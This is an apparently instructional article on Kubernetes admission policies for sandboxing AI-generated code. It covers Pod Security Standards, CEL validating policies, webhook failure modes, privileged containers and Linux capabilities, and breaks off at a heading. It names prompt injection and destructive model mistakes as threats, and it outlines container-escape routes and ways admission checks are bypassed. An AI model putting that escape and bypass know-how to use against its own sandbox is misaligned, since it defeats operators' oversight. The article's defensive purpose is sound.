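# Kubernetes admission policies for pods that run untrusted or model-generated code

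## Pods, nodes and the kernel that containers share

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software in containers across a group of machines. A container is one or more ordinary processes to which the Linux kernel exposes only part of the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program goes through it to reach files, memory, devices and the network. Developers of AI systems now use Kubernetes to run code that a language model has just written and nobody has reviewed. Before a container starts, Kubernetes can compare its requested settings with an admission policy and refuse the request. Which settings the policy should refuse depends on what confines the container and what is outside it.

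Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* divides a Kubernetes installation, called a cluster, into a control plane, which makes decisions for the whole cluster, and nodes, the physical or virtual machines that run the workloads. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node. It consists of one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage volumes. Most pods have a single container, according to Kubernetes' *Pods*, and in that case "pod" and "container" mean nearly the same thing.

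### From a request to a running process

A service might let people ask a language model questions about a spreadsheet, then run the Python script the model writes in response. To run the script, the service can send Kubernetes a pod specification, a structured document that names the container image (the program's packaged files), the command to run, the volumes to attach and the security settings. More often it sends a Job, an object that represents a one-off task, and a controller in the control plane creates the pod from a template inside the Job.

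A request to create a pod goes to the API server, the front end of the control plane. The API server authenticates the requester, checks whether they may create pods, applies the admission policy, and stores the pod in etcd, the cluster's database. None of the pod's containers has started yet. The scheduler watches for pods without a node and chooses one for each based on the pod's resource requests, hardware and policy constraints, the location of data, and interference from other workloads. The kubelet, an agent on the chosen node, is then responsible for running the containers in the pod's specification and keeping them healthy.

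The kubelet starts containers through a container runtime, such as containerd, which fetches images and manages containers on the node. containerd's *Architecture of The CRI Plugin* gives the sequence for a pod with one container. When the kubelet requests a pod, containerd creates a separate network view for it, starts a placeholder called the pause container, and puts the placeholder inside the pod's namespaces and cgroups, two kernel features covered in the next part. It pulls the image if the node lacks a copy. On a further call from the kubelet, it creates the application container inside the same namespaces and cgroups and starts it. containerd relies on a lower-level program such as runc to create and start containers, as IBM Developer explains. runc calls the kernel to apply each restriction, then launches the command, in this case Python, as another Linux process on the node.

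The kubelet calls RunPodSandbox on the container runtime to create a pod's environment before any container starts (Kubernetes, 2016). The name misleads newcomers because every pod gets a "PodSandbox", whether or not the runtime adds an extra barrier. Each runtime builds the environment in its own way. With runc, containerd uses only the kernel's ordinary features, whereas Kata Containers, a sandboxed runtime, starts a virtual machine at this step.

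Admission is a good place for a check because users can change only a handful of a pod's fields after it is created, and the security settings of its containers are not among them. A check at creation therefore holds for most of what matters over the pod's life. However, a user with the right permissions can replace a container's image or add a temporary debugging container to a running pod, so a policy has to cover those requests too. The API server cannot block static pods, because the kubelet takes them directly from its own node.

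### What confines an ordinary container

Linux has no single feature called a container. The runtime assembles one from several kernel features, each with a different job.

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes what appears to be its own copy of a system-wide resource. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, covering mount points, process IDs, the network, inter-process communication, the hostname, clocks, user IDs and the root of the cgroup tree. With the process-ID namespace, a script that lists running programs shows those in its own container but not the kubelet. A Kubernetes namespace is a different thing. It is a named group of API objects, useful for permissions and policy, and does not isolate processes.

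The Linux manual page *cgroups(7)* defines control groups, or cgroups, as hierarchical groups of processes whose resource use the kernel can limit and monitor. When a container nears its processor limit, the kernel slows it down, and when it exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills it. These limits protect other containers on the node from a runaway script, but they don't keep those containers' data private.

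Unix systems traditionally exempt the root user from all permission checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's privileges into capabilities, which software can turn on and off separately, according to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. A process can therefore be allowed to change file ownership without being allowed to reconfigure the network. Runtimes grant containers only some capabilities by default, so root inside an ordinary container has fewer privileges than root on the node.

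Programs request services from the kernel through system calls, and seccomp (secure computing mode) restricts a process to the calls its profile allows. Container runtimes usually ship a default profile. Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* recommends it over custom profiles, which break when applications change and are hard to manage in large numbers. A pod that specifies no profile may run without a seccomp filter, depending on the kubelet's configuration.

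AppArmor and SELinux provide mandatory access control, in which the administrator sets rules that a process cannot waive, even for files it owns. AppArmor attaches a profile to a program and identifies files by path. SELinux labels processes and files and checks each access against a policy for those labels. A Linux node usually has only one of them.

The pod specification can adjust all of these features, mostly through its security context, the group of fields that set users, capabilities, privilege and kernel filters.

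| Kernel feature | What it limits | Pod fields that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | What a process can see | `hostNetwork`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC`, `hostUsers` |
| Cgroups | How much it can consume | `resources.limits` |
| Capabilities | Which root powers it holds | `capabilities` |
| Seccomp | Which system calls it can make | `seccompProfile` |
| AppArmor | Which files and powers a program can use | `appArmorProfile` |
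| SELinux | Which labelled objects a process can use | `seLinuxOptions` |

One further field, `privileged`, cancels the last four rows at once.

### One kernel for every container on the node

When the spreadsheet script opens a file, the kernel compares the system call with the seccomp profile, looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, compares the file's permissions with the script's user ID and capabilities, and consults AppArmor or SELinux. It also charges the memory used to the container's cgroup. These checks are independent layers of defence against a mistake in one setting, but the same kernel carries them all out, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel also controls the checks. That kernel also serves the kubelet and all the other ordinary containers on the node.

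Containers are processes that share a kernel, while each virtual machine has its own. Containers also mount file systems such as `/proc` and `/sys` from the host, through which the kernel exposes information about itself. For these reasons, Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, a guide to sharing a cluster between parties, rates the isolation of containers as weaker than that of virtual machines.

Code can therefore escape a container through a dangerous setting or through a flaw in the kernel or the runtime. An admission policy can almost eliminate the risk from dangerous settings, because it can refuse any pod that requests them. It can only reduce the risk from flaws, by limiting how much kernel code a container can reach. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a seccomp profile that rejects `unshare`, a system call used to exploit CVE-2022-0185, a 2022 kernel vulnerability. The same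 page warns that attackers can still exploit flaws through the calls a profile allows, and any useful program needs many calls. Sandboxed runtimes such as gVisor and Kata Containers are designed to reduce this remaining risk by putting a second kernel, or a program acting as one, between the container and the host.

### AI workloads that run untrusted code

Untrusted code here means code that nobody has reviewed before it runs. The spreadsheet service is a code interpreter, in which a chat assistant runs a short script and reads the output. Coding agents work for longer, editing files, installing packages and running tests in a loop. In March 2026 the Kubernetes project described agents as long-lived workloads that are idle most of the time and need a persistent place to write and execute code, which is often untrusted. Such a pod accumulates files and credentials over days, so an attacker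 who compromises it gains more than they would from a pod that lives for ten seconds. Google's November 2025 post *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* put the demand at up to tens of thousands of isolated environments in parallel, too many for people to review the scripts before they run.

Reinforcement-learning environments also belong on this list. During training, a model attempts tasks, often programming tasks, and receives a score for each attempt, so a cluster must run every attempt, including the strange ones from early in training. Evaluations run model-written code to measure what a model can do, and an evaluation of hacking skill encourages the model to attack something. Workers that process uploaded datasets or models may run no model-written code, but they are on the list because some file formats carry executable code. Python's pickle format, long common for model weights, can run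 commands as soon as a program loads the file.

In each of these cases, an engineer who meant no harm wrote the pod specification but did not write the code that runs in the pod. That code can still be harmful. A model may make a destructive mistake, follow instructions that a third party planted in a web page or document it was reading (prompt injection), or install a malicious package.

The API server cannot distinguish these cases from harmless ones by checking the pod's specification. The command might be "run the script in this folder", and the specification is identical whether the script draws a chart or searches for credentials. When an agent writes the code, the code does not exist yet when the API server decides whether to admit the pod. A policy therefore has to give every such pod only the permissions it would give the worst script that might arrive. Waiting for signs of trouble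 is no substitute, because a package's installation script can run before the main task begins and already has access to everything the pod can reach. In practice, this means assuming that a pod is hostile from its first instruction. Kubernetes likewise treats untrusted workloads as malicious when it recommends sandboxing.

Strict rules are easier to justify for a code interpreter than for a coding agent, even if most generated scripts are harmless and the rules will break some of them. A script that analyses a spreadsheet has no use for the node's files, devices or process list, but a coding agent may need to install system packages as root or build container images.

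### The node, the cluster's API and the network

The node is the nearest target for untrusted code. Code that escapes its container can reach the host's processes and files, including other pods' containers and volumes. The pod specification has its greatest effect at this level because it determines whether the container shares the node's namespaces, mounts the node's directories, holds extra capabilities or runs privileged, and whether its memory is limited. If a pod has none of this extra access or privilege, an attacker has to find a flaw in the kernel or the runtime to escape.

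According to Kubernetes, giving each customer separate nodes lowers the risk only slightly, because a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods on the node, to move through the cluster. For workloads from mutually hostile parties, Microsoft's *Secure container access* advises trusting only a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. It treats the entire cluster as the security domain and recommends physically isolated clusters. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* says that tenants who run untrusted code in a shared cluster will probably need strict network policies and sandboxed pods. The two recommendations differ considerably in cost, but neither treats the kernel features of an ordinary container as enough.

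An attacker can also target the cluster through its API without escaping the container. Each pod runs under a service account, a non-human identity that software uses to identify itself to the API server. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that, by default, Kubernetes places a credential for that account, the service-account token, inside the pod, where any code in the container can normally read it. If nobody chooses an account, the pod gets its namespace's default one, which has permission to do little more than discover which APIs exist. The token becomes dangerous when an administrator has given the account wider rights, such as permission to read secrets or create pods. The pod specification selects the account and can keep the token out of the pod by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false, but role-based access control, which is configured in separate objects, determines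 what the token permits.

A pod specification has less control over other systems on the network than over any other target. By default, all pods in a cluster can communicate with each other over unencrypted connections and look up the names of services in every Kubernetes namespace. A specification can increase this exposure by requesting the node's own network, but it has no field that forbids outgoing connections. Blocking them requires a NetworkPolicy, which Kubernetes' *Security* lists as a separate mechanism for filtering traffic between pods and to networks outside the cluster. A NetworkPolicy works only if the cluster's network plugin supports it; otherwise Kubernetes accepts the object, but it has no effect. A pod can therefore pass every admission check on its own settings and still send customer data to an unauthorized server outside the cluster.

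## How Kubernetes admits or rejects a pod

The API server handles every request to create a pod in the same order: authentication, authorization, mutating admission, schema validation, validating admission and storage. A cluster's own security rules apply during the two admission stages. A rule's stage determines whether it checks the version of the pod that will start. Some ways of running code on a node bypass admission.

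### From request to stored pod

When the spreadsheet service requests a pod, the API server first identifies the sender, usually from a token or a client certificate. According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, a request with an invalid token fails with a 401 error. If anonymous access is on, as it is by default in most configurations, a request with no token continues under the name `system:anonymous`. The API server then checks what the sender is authorized to do, and `system:anonymous` can do almost nothing unless an administrator has granted it rights.

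Authorization does not check a pod's settings, so a user authorized to create an ordinary pod in a namespace is also authorized to create a privileged one. Admission exists partly to check those settings.

Admission controllers are pieces of code inside the API server that examine a request before the server stores anything. They run in two phases, and in the first, the mutating phase, they may change the pod. The LimitRanger controller, for example, can add a default CPU request to a pod that has none. Administrators can add their own changes through webhooks, programs outside the API server that it calls over HTTPS. One common webhook adds a network proxy container to every new pod.

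The API server then checks that the resulting pod is valid, with the right types of values and no contradictory fields. KubeDojo's *Module 5.4*, part of a Kubernetes course, places this check between the mutating and validating webhooks. The check rejects mistakes, such as a container that is privileged but also forbids privilege escalation. Dangerous pods can still pass, since a privileged container is valid.

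In the validating phase, controllers can accept or reject the pod but can no longer change it. The API server evaluates ValidatingAdmissionPolicies before it calls validating webhooks. A rejection in either phase ends the request and returns an error to the sender. If nothing rejects the pod, the API server stores it.

Security rules belong in the validating phase, where every rule checks the finished pod. Mutating controllers can also reject requests, but they run earlier, and several can change the same field in turn, so the result depends on their order (Kubernetes, 2018). Suppose a rule against extra capabilities runs in the mutating phase and a webhook then adds a proxy container that has them. The rule has approved the pod without checking that container. A rule that runs too early may also reject a pod for lacking a seccomp profile that a later controller would have added.

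### The three Pod Security Standards

Most cluster administrators do not need to write their basic rules from scratch, because Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels, each listing fields and their allowed values.

**Privileged** has no restrictions, so it permits known ways of gaining control of the node. It is for system software that trusted administrators run, such as storage drivers and network plugins.

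**Baseline** blocks those known routes but accepts a pod that specifies only the minimum settings. The Kubernetes project designed it to be easy for developers of ordinary, non-critical applications to adopt.

**Restricted** includes all of Baseline and adds current hardening practices, but is compatible with fewer workloads. It is intended for operators of security-critical applications and for less-trusted users.

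Baseline mostly forbids unsafe values, so a field that the author left out usually passes. Restricted also requires certain fields to be present. For instance, a pod with no seccomp profile passes Baseline but fails Restricted. This difference matters for untrusted code because the defaults that apply to an empty field vary between nodes and runtimes. At both levels, the whole pod fails if any container breaks a rule.

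Kubernetes defines no level between Privileged and Baseline. The project says that workloads needing more than Baseline allows have needs too specific for a standard profile, and that administrators should write a policy for each case. If a coding agent needs one extra permission, its operator can either move it to Privileged, which removes every check, or replace the standard with custom rules for the agent's namespace.

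The Restricted Pod Security Standard is the sensible starting point for pods that run model-generated code, but it has no rules on service-account tokens, writable root filesystems, memory limits or the choice of container runtime.

### Pod Security Admission

The standards are only definitions. Pod Security Admission is the built-in controller that applies them, and an administrator configures it mainly by putting labels on a namespace. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three modes:

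- `enforce` rejects a pod that violates the chosen level.
- `audit` allows the pod and records the violation in the audit log.
- `warn` allows the pod and returns a warning to whoever sent the request.

A namespace can use any combination of modes, with a different level for each. An administrator who wants to tighten an existing namespace can set `warn` and `audit` to Restricted while `enforce` stays at Baseline, fix the pods that turn up, and then raise `enforce`. The labels for a namespace that runs generated code might look like this:

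```yaml
pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.37
pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn-version: latest
```

The version labels matter because the standards change. In v1.34, for example, Baseline gained a rule against setting the host field in health probes. A namespace pinned to v1.33 does not apply that rule, even on a newer cluster. Pinning prevents an upgrade from blocking pods that used to work, but the namespace gets no new rules until someone updates the pinned version. With the labels above, the warnings follow the latest rules and show which pods a newer pin would refuse.

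Pod Security Admission is enabled by default, but its default policy doesn't reject any pods. A namespace without Pod Security labels uses the cluster-wide default, which is Privileged unless an administrator has changed it. Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards by Configuring the Built-in Admission Controller* explains how to set a stricter default in the API server's configuration, so that new namespaces are protected from the start.

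The same configuration file can exempt named users, namespaces or runtime classes. An exempt request skips all three modes, so it leaves no warning and no audit record of a violation. Exempting a user covers only the pods that the user creates directly. If the user creates a Deployment, which keeps a set number of identical pods running, a controller creates the pods under its own account, so the exemption doesn't cover them. The Kubernetes documentation advises against exempting the controller's account, because that would exempt anyone who can create a Deployment.

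#### Why a forbidden Job is accepted

`enforce` applies only to pods, whereas `audit` and `warn` also apply to Deployments, Jobs and other objects that contain a pod template. Warnings on templates let people find out about violations sooner. Enforcing rules on templates would be unreliable because third-party extensions can define new object types with a pod template anywhere inside them, and the built-in controller cannot recognize them all. Mutating admission may also change the pod that a controller creates from a template. Every route ends in a request to create a pod, so Kubernetes can enforce the rules reliably at that point.

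If the spreadsheet service submits a Job whose pod template includes a forbidden setting, the API server accepts the Job, perhaps with a warning that the service's client library ignores. The API server then rejects the pod when the Job controller tries to create it. The controller records the failure as an event and retries later. The Job exists but never starts, and unless the service reads the Job's events, it will wait until its own deadline passes.

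### Writing further rules

A cluster that runs untrusted code needs some rules that the standards lack. Kubernetes has two built-in ways to write them, and administrators can also install a separate policy engine such as Kyverno or OPA Gatekeeper. A pod must satisfy every validating rule that matches it, whichever of these sources the rule comes from, so no rule can override another's rejection.

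#### ValidatingAdmissionPolicy

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy holds one or more expressions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. The API server evaluates them itself, without calling another program. This expression accepts a pod only if its author has explicitly turned off the automatic service-account token:

```
has(object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken) &&
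object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken == false
```

Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* has no effect without a second object, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding, which specifies where the policy applies and whether a violation leads to a denial, a warning or an audit entry. The binding can also supply a parameter object, such as a list of approved image registries, so that one policy can use different values in different namespaces.

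An expression can read the new object, any previous version, the details of the request and its sender, the namespace and the parameters. It can also check the sender's permissions. It cannot look up arbitrary objects or contact an outside service. A policy can therefore refuse a pod that requests the node's network, but it cannot check that a NetworkPolicy covers the pod or that a trusted party signed its image.

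If an expression evaluates to false, the binding's action applies. If the API server cannot evaluate the expression, the policy's `failurePolicy` decides the outcome. The default, `Fail`, treats the error as a violation, and `Ignore` lets the request continue. This setting covers only errors and misconfiguration, according to Red Hat's *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]*. `Ignore` therefore does not weaken a rule that works, but it leaves a broken rule unenforced.

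Two mistakes can make a policy look active when it isn't. The first is misspelling the policy's name in the binding. The API server ignores a binding that points to a nonexistent policy, according to OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform. The second is deleting the parameter object when the binding sets `parameterNotFoundAction` to `Allow`, which makes every request pass.

Expressions also need to account for fields that may be missing. *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design proposal, includes a sample policy against privileged containers that checks only the pod's main containers, so a privileged init container, which runs before the main ones start, would pass. The sample also reads each container's security context without checking that it exists. An ordinary container without one can therefore cause an error, which the sample's `Fail` setting turns into a refusal. The version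 in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* fixes both problems by also checking init and debugging containers and testing whether each field exists.

#### MutatingAdmissionPolicy

MutatingAdmissionPolicy uses the same language to change objects. It became stable in v1.36, according to the newsletter DevOpsCube. An administrator can use it to add a missing seccomp profile to every pod in a namespace, which previously required a webhook.

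A mutating policy is convenient for people who write pod specifications, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that rejects unsafe pods. If its `failurePolicy` is `Ignore` and the evaluation fails, the API server skips the change and the pod continues without the safe setting. Another mutating controller may also overwrite the value. A validating rule that requires the same setting catches both problems. Mutation works best for filling in empty fields. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a webhook that overwrites values the author chose may confuse users and stop controllers from working properly. The same concern applies to mutating policies.

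#### Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper

Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper are policy engines that normally run as pods in the cluster. Kyverno policies are Kubernetes objects. Gatekeeper is built on Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general policy engine, and its rules traditionally use OPA's language, Rego. Both connect to the API server through webhooks. According to the training company KodeKloud, the API server sends Kyverno the request, and Kyverno finds the matching policies and replies with either changes to make or a decision to allow or deny the request.

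The main reason to use an engine is that it can look up other objects in the cluster and consult outside services, for example to verify an image's signature. Engines can also scan existing objects and report those that violate a new rule.

Using a policy engine through a webhook makes admission depend on another program being up and reachable. If the engine does not answer within the webhook's time limit, which is ten seconds by default and at most thirty, the API server applies the webhook's `failurePolicy`. With `Ignore`, it admits pods without the engine's check, so anyone able to stop or overload the engine can disable its rules. With `Fail`, an outage blocks every pod that the webhook matches, possibly including replacements for the engine's own pods. Administrators usually avoid that deadlock by excluding the engine's namespace from the webhook, but they must then closely restrict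 who can create pods there.

`Fail` is safer for untrusted code because a delayed script does less harm than an unchecked pod. An operator who chooses `Ignore` for availability should at least monitor the API server's count of requests that passed because a webhook failed. KEP-5793 recommends this metric for spotting unreachable webhooks.

Built-in policies are better for rules about the pod's own fields because they don't depend on a network connection that could fail. A policy engine makes sense for checks that need outside information.

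| Mechanism | Information it can use | On an error or timeout | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod Security Admission | The pod and its namespace's labels | Some errors lead it to apply the latest Restricted level | Anyone who can edit the namespace's labels or the API server's settings |
| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Old and new object, sender, namespace, parameters | `Fail` treats it as a violation, `Ignore` continues | Anyone who can edit the policy, its binding or its parameters |
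| MutatingAdmissionPolicy | The same | `Fail` rejects, `Ignore` skips the change | The same |
| Kyverno or Gatekeeper | The request, other cluster objects, outside services | `Fail` rejects, `Ignore` admits unchecked | Anyone who can edit the webhook configuration or the engine's policies |

### Protecting the policies themselves

The last column of the table shows a weak point in many clusters. Kubernetes' built-in `admin` role for a namespace does not allow changing the namespace's labels, but a portal that lets teams manage their own namespaces may grant that right. A team could then lower `enforce` to Privileged. If a binding selects namespaces by a custom label, the team could also remove that label and take its namespace out of scope. Selecting by `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, which the API server sets to the namespace's name, avoids this.

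The API server does not apply API-based admission policies or webhooks to changes in the objects that define them, because a faulty rule could otherwise block its own repair. A user with enough rights can therefore delete a policy, and nothing in the admission chain will stop them. When a cluster starts or recovers from a backup, the API server may also accept requests before the policies exist.

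Kubernetes v1.36 can close these gaps by loading policies from files on the API server's disk (Kubernetes, 2026). The API server reads the files before it serves any request and evaluates their rules before those created through the API. File-based rules can also cover admission configuration, so a rule can block edits to or deletion of any policy with a certain label. An administrator can fix a bad rule by editing its file, without an API request. The API server won't start if a file is invalid, but if an invalid change is made while it is running, the previous rules stay in force.

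File-based policies cannot use parameter objects, and webhooks loaded from files need a fixed URL. Kubernetes does not synchronize the files, so a cluster with several API servers needs identical copies on each. An API server with outdated files applies the outdated rules to the requests it receives. Customers of managed Kubernetes services generally cannot access these files and depend on the provider to offer the feature.

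Manifest-based admission control was experimental (alpha) in Kubernetes v1.36 and reached beta in v1.37, released in August 2026. That is still the newest version, with v1.38 planned for 16 December. KEP-5793 requires the feature to be on by default in beta, but the v1.37 announcement does not give the default, so administrators need to check the `ManifestBasedAdmissionControlConfig` setting on their API servers to confirm that it is on. Even then, the feature has no effect until someone supplies a directory of policy files. Full release requires feedback from at least two production users and stable production use over at least two releases, so it is too early to make this the only safeguard.

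### Debugging containers and other changes to a running pod

An ephemeral container is a temporary container added to a running pod for debugging. The request to add one goes to `pods/ephemeralcontainers`, a subresource, which is a separate address under the pod with its own permissions. The untrusted code may have been running for hours by then. The debugging container shares the pod's network with that code and often has more tools and privileges than the original container.

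Admission runs on requests to add an ephemeral container, but a custom policy applies to them only if its match rules list the `pods/ephemeralcontainers` subresource and include the `UPDATE` operation. Listing `pods` covers only the pod object itself. The corrected sample policy against privileged containers inspects ephemeral containers but lists only `pods`, so it does not run when someone adds one. Pod Security Admission does not need this match rule, because it already checks requests to the subresource and the Pod Security Standards include ephemeral containers in their rules.

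Changes to a pod's CPU and memory settings go through a separate subresource, `pods/resize`. A rule that caps memory at creation must also match this subresource, or a user with access to it can raise the limit later.

The simplest option is to grant neither permission in namespaces that run untrusted code. An engineer who needs to investigate a problem can usually reproduce it in a separate pod.

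### What admission never checks

Admission acts on API requests, so a new policy does not affect pods that are already running. When an administrator changes a namespace's `enforce` label, Pod Security Admission checks the namespace's existing pods and returns warnings about violations, but it does not stop the pods. This hardly matters for a short-lived code interpreter, because the next pod has to meet the new rule. For a coding agent's long-lived pod, an administrator has to delete and recreate the pod for the rule to take effect. Later edits to the pod may not reveal a violation, because Pod Security Admission ignores updates that change only a pod's ordinary metadata, deadline or scheduling tolerations.

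**Static pods.** The kubelet runs each static pod from a file on the node and creates a copy in the API so that people can see it. Rejecting the copy hides the pod but doesn't stop it. Anyone who can write to the kubelet's manifest directory can therefore run a pod with any settings, and file permissions on the node are the only protection. Kubernetes v1.37 slightly reduces what such a pod can obtain by fixing a bug that let static pods refer to Secrets and ConfigMaps, the API objects that hold credentials and configuration. Direct access to etcd or to the node's container runtime also bypasses admission.

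**Commands sent into a running container.** The `kubectl exec` command connects to a container and starts a process there. Admission controllers receive this request as a `CONNECT` operation on `pods/exec`, so a policy can read the command and refuse the connection. If the command starts a shell or a Python interpreter, admission controllers can't inspect what the user then sends over the open connection. Some services keep a pod running and send each new script into it this way. The API server checks such a pod only once, so the pod's settings have to be safe for every script it runs.

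Admission rules do not apply when running code downloads a malicious package, reads a mounted file or connects to an outside server, because these actions are not Kubernetes API requests. Code that obtains a service-account token can send requests to the API server, but admission covers only some of them. The usual policies apply if the code tries to create another pod, but not if it tries to read the namespace's secrets, because reads bypass admission and only authorization can refuse them.

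## Privileged containers, added capabilities and root users

The security context in a pod specification determines how much of the node's root authority the pod's processes have. A container with `privileged` set gets nearly all of it. A container with no security context runs as the user set in its image, often root, and typically has 14 capabilities. The Baseline policy allows these defaults. The Restricted policy normally leaves a container with a non-root user, at most one capability and a filter on its system calls.

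### What the privileged flag removes

Setting `privileged: true` on a container makes the runtime skip most of its usual restrictions. In containerd, the option makes eight changes to the container's configuration, according to the Go package index pkg.go.dev. The table shows the effects of these changes and how devices are handled.

| Protection | Ordinary container | Privileged container |
|---|---|---|
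| Capabilities | The runtime's default set | Every capability the runtime itself holds |
| Devices | A few harmless ones, such as `/dev/null` | The node's devices, including its disks |
| Seccomp | The specified profile or the node's default | No filter |
| AppArmor | The runtime's default profile, where the node supports it | No profile |
| SELinux | A confined type, where the node supports it | No confinement |
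| Sensitive paths in `/proc` and `/sys` | Hidden or read-only | Visible and writable |

The `privileged` flag overrides other fields in the same specification. According to Kubernetes, a privileged container runs without a seccomp filter even if the specification names a seccomp profile. A reviewer who sees `RuntimeDefault` in the file could easily conclude that the filter is active.

Linux represents hardware as files under `/dev`. Docker's engine adds every host device to a privileged container, according to a copy of its source code kept by Co-op Cloud. A root process that can open the node's disk as a device can read and change the data on it directly, even though the container's mount namespace hides the node's files.

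Paths under `/proc` and `/sys` are sensitive because they come from the shared kernel. By default, containerd hides `/proc/kcore`, which exposes the machine's memory, along with `/proc/keys`, `/sys/firmware` and several others, according to a copy of its code published by NetApp. Writing to files under `/proc/sys` changes the kernel's behaviour.

A privileged container keeps its own namespaces and cgroup, so it still has a separate network and process list unless the pod is configured to share the node's. This isolation offers little protection against a process that holds every capability and can open the node's disk.

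A privileged container is unsafe even when it runs as an ordinary user. Its process normally starts without effective capabilities, but it has no seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux confinement and can become root through any suitable program in the image. A privileged helper in the same pod as an ordinary container is also a risk, because untrusted code can attack the helper through their shared network address and any shared volumes.

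The Baseline policy forbids the `privileged` flag on main, init and ephemeral containers, as well as HostProcess containers, the Windows equivalent. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to grant the specific capabilities a program needs instead of using privileged mode. That advice suits a trusted network plugin better than untrusted code, because some single capabilities are nearly as powerful as privileged mode.

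### The capabilities of an ordinary container

The kernel records each process's capabilities as bits and shows them as a hexadecimal number in `/proc/<pid>/status`. The `CapEff` line gives the effective set, which the kernel checks when the process attempts a privileged action. Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container* shows this line for two containers running as root, one with no capability settings and one with `NET_ADMIN` and `SYS_TIME` added. The table also includes a privileged container, on a kernel that defines 41 capabilities, and a container that drops all capabilities.

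| Container, running as root | `CapEff` | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | `00000000a80425fb` | 14 |
| `NET_ADMIN` and `SYS_TIME` added | `00000000aa0435fb` | 16 |
| Privileged | `000001ffffffffff` | 41 |
| `drop: ["ALL"]` | `0000000000000000` | 0 |

If the container in the first row runs as an ordinary user, its effective set is normally empty as well. But its bounding set, which limits what a program started later can gain, still contains the 14 capabilities. Dropping `ALL` empties the bounding set too, so it is worth doing even for a container that never runs as root.

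#### What Baseline lets a pod add

Baseline allows a container to list the following 13 capabilities under `capabilities.add`:

| Capability | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `AUDIT_WRITE` | Writing records to the kernel's audit log |
| `CHOWN` | Changing the owner of any file |
| `DAC_OVERRIDE` | Bypassing read, write and execute permissions on files |
| `FOWNER` | Acting as the owner of any file, for example to change its permissions |
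| `FSETID` | Keeping the set-user-ID and set-group-ID bits on a modified file |
| `KILL` | Sending signals to other users' processes |
| `MKNOD` | Creating device files |
| `NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Listening on ports below 1024 |
| `SETFCAP` | Attaching capabilities to a program file |
| `SETGID` | Switching to other group IDs |
| `SETPCAP` | Changing the process's own capability sets |
| `SETUID` | Switching to other user IDs |
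| `SYS_CHROOT` | Changing a process's root directory |

Other controls limit what a container can do with capabilities such as `CHOWN` and `MKNOD`. `CHOWN` applies only to files that the container can reach. A process with `MKNOD` can create a device file for the node's disk but normally can't open it, because the runtime also restricts device access through the container's cgroup.

The Restricted profile requires every container's `drop` list to include `ALL` and allows only `NET_BIND_SERVICE` in its `add` list. A pod that lists all 41 capabilities in `drop` but omits `ALL` fails the check. Few generated scripts need `NET_BIND_SERVICE`, because a web server can listen on port 8080 instead, or the pod can set `net.ipv4.ip_unprivileged_port_start`, a kernel parameter that Baseline allows, to let non-root users bind lower ports.

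#### The gap around NET_RAW

The default set contains `NET_RAW`, which is missing from the Baseline list. The source code of Docker's engine lists 14 defaults, the 13 above and `NET_RAW`. The first row of the bitmap table also includes `NET_RAW`, as bit 13.

The Baseline Pod Security Standard checks only the capabilities that a pod's specification adds, not those the runtime grants by default. It therefore rejects a pod whose specification adds `NET_RAW` but accepts one that lists no capabilities and receives `NET_RAW` from the runtime. Defaults vary between runtimes, so the same pod may have `NET_RAW` on one node and lack it on another.

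The `NET_RAW` capability lets a process build its own network packets, including packets with a false sender address. Tenable's *5.2.8 Minimize the admission of containers with the NET_RAW capability*, a check from a widely used hardening benchmark, recommends that all containers drop it. Palo Alto Networks rates its own check for the same setting "low" severity, but notes that attackers can use the capability for many kinds of network attack. Pods that run untrusted code lose almost nothing by dropping it. Its main ordinary use is the `ping` command, which can work without it if the pod sets the safe kernel parameter `net.ipv4.ping_group_range`.

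### Capabilities that reach beyond the container

Whether an added capability endangers the node depends largely on whether Linux confines it to one of the container's namespaces.

`SYS_MODULE` allows a process to load modules, which are code that runs inside the kernel. The whole node shares one kernel, so no namespace can contain the effect. In a pod without a user namespace, this capability gives untrusted code control of the node and every container on it.

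`SYS_ADMIN` covers many unrelated administrative operations, including mounting file systems and creating or joining namespaces. Programs often need it for one modest purpose, such as mounting a FUSE file system, whose contents an ordinary program supplies. The kernel cannot grant only that part, so the program gets the rest too. An operator should treat a request for `SYS_ADMIN` almost like a request for privileged mode.

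`SYS_PTRACE` allows a process to inspect and alter other processes, including their memory. In an ordinary pod, it can reach only processes in the same container. If the pod shares the node's process list, the process can reach the kubelet and the processes of other pods, along with any passwords or keys in their memory. The capability is usually requested for debuggers, but a debugger normally doesn't need it to examine a program it started.

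`NET_ADMIN` lets a process change network interfaces, routes and firewall rules in the pod's own network, or in the node's if the pod uses that instead. Even within the pod's network, code can use it to remove firewall rules set up by a helper container, such as those that force all traffic through a proxy. It also gives code access to parts of the kernel's networking code that an ordinary process can't use, so there are more flaws to exploit.

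The `SYS_TIME` capability lets a container set the node's clock. All containers on the node share that clock, so one container can disrupt certificate checks and log timestamps for the others.

A custom rule should list the capabilities it allows, as both standards do, instead of those it forbids. Linux 5.8 moved some of the powers of `SYS_ADMIN` into two new capabilities, `BPF` and `PERFMON`, and a list of forbidden capabilities written before then would have missed both. Such a list also has to include `ALL`, which adds every capability.

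### Stopping a process from gaining privileges

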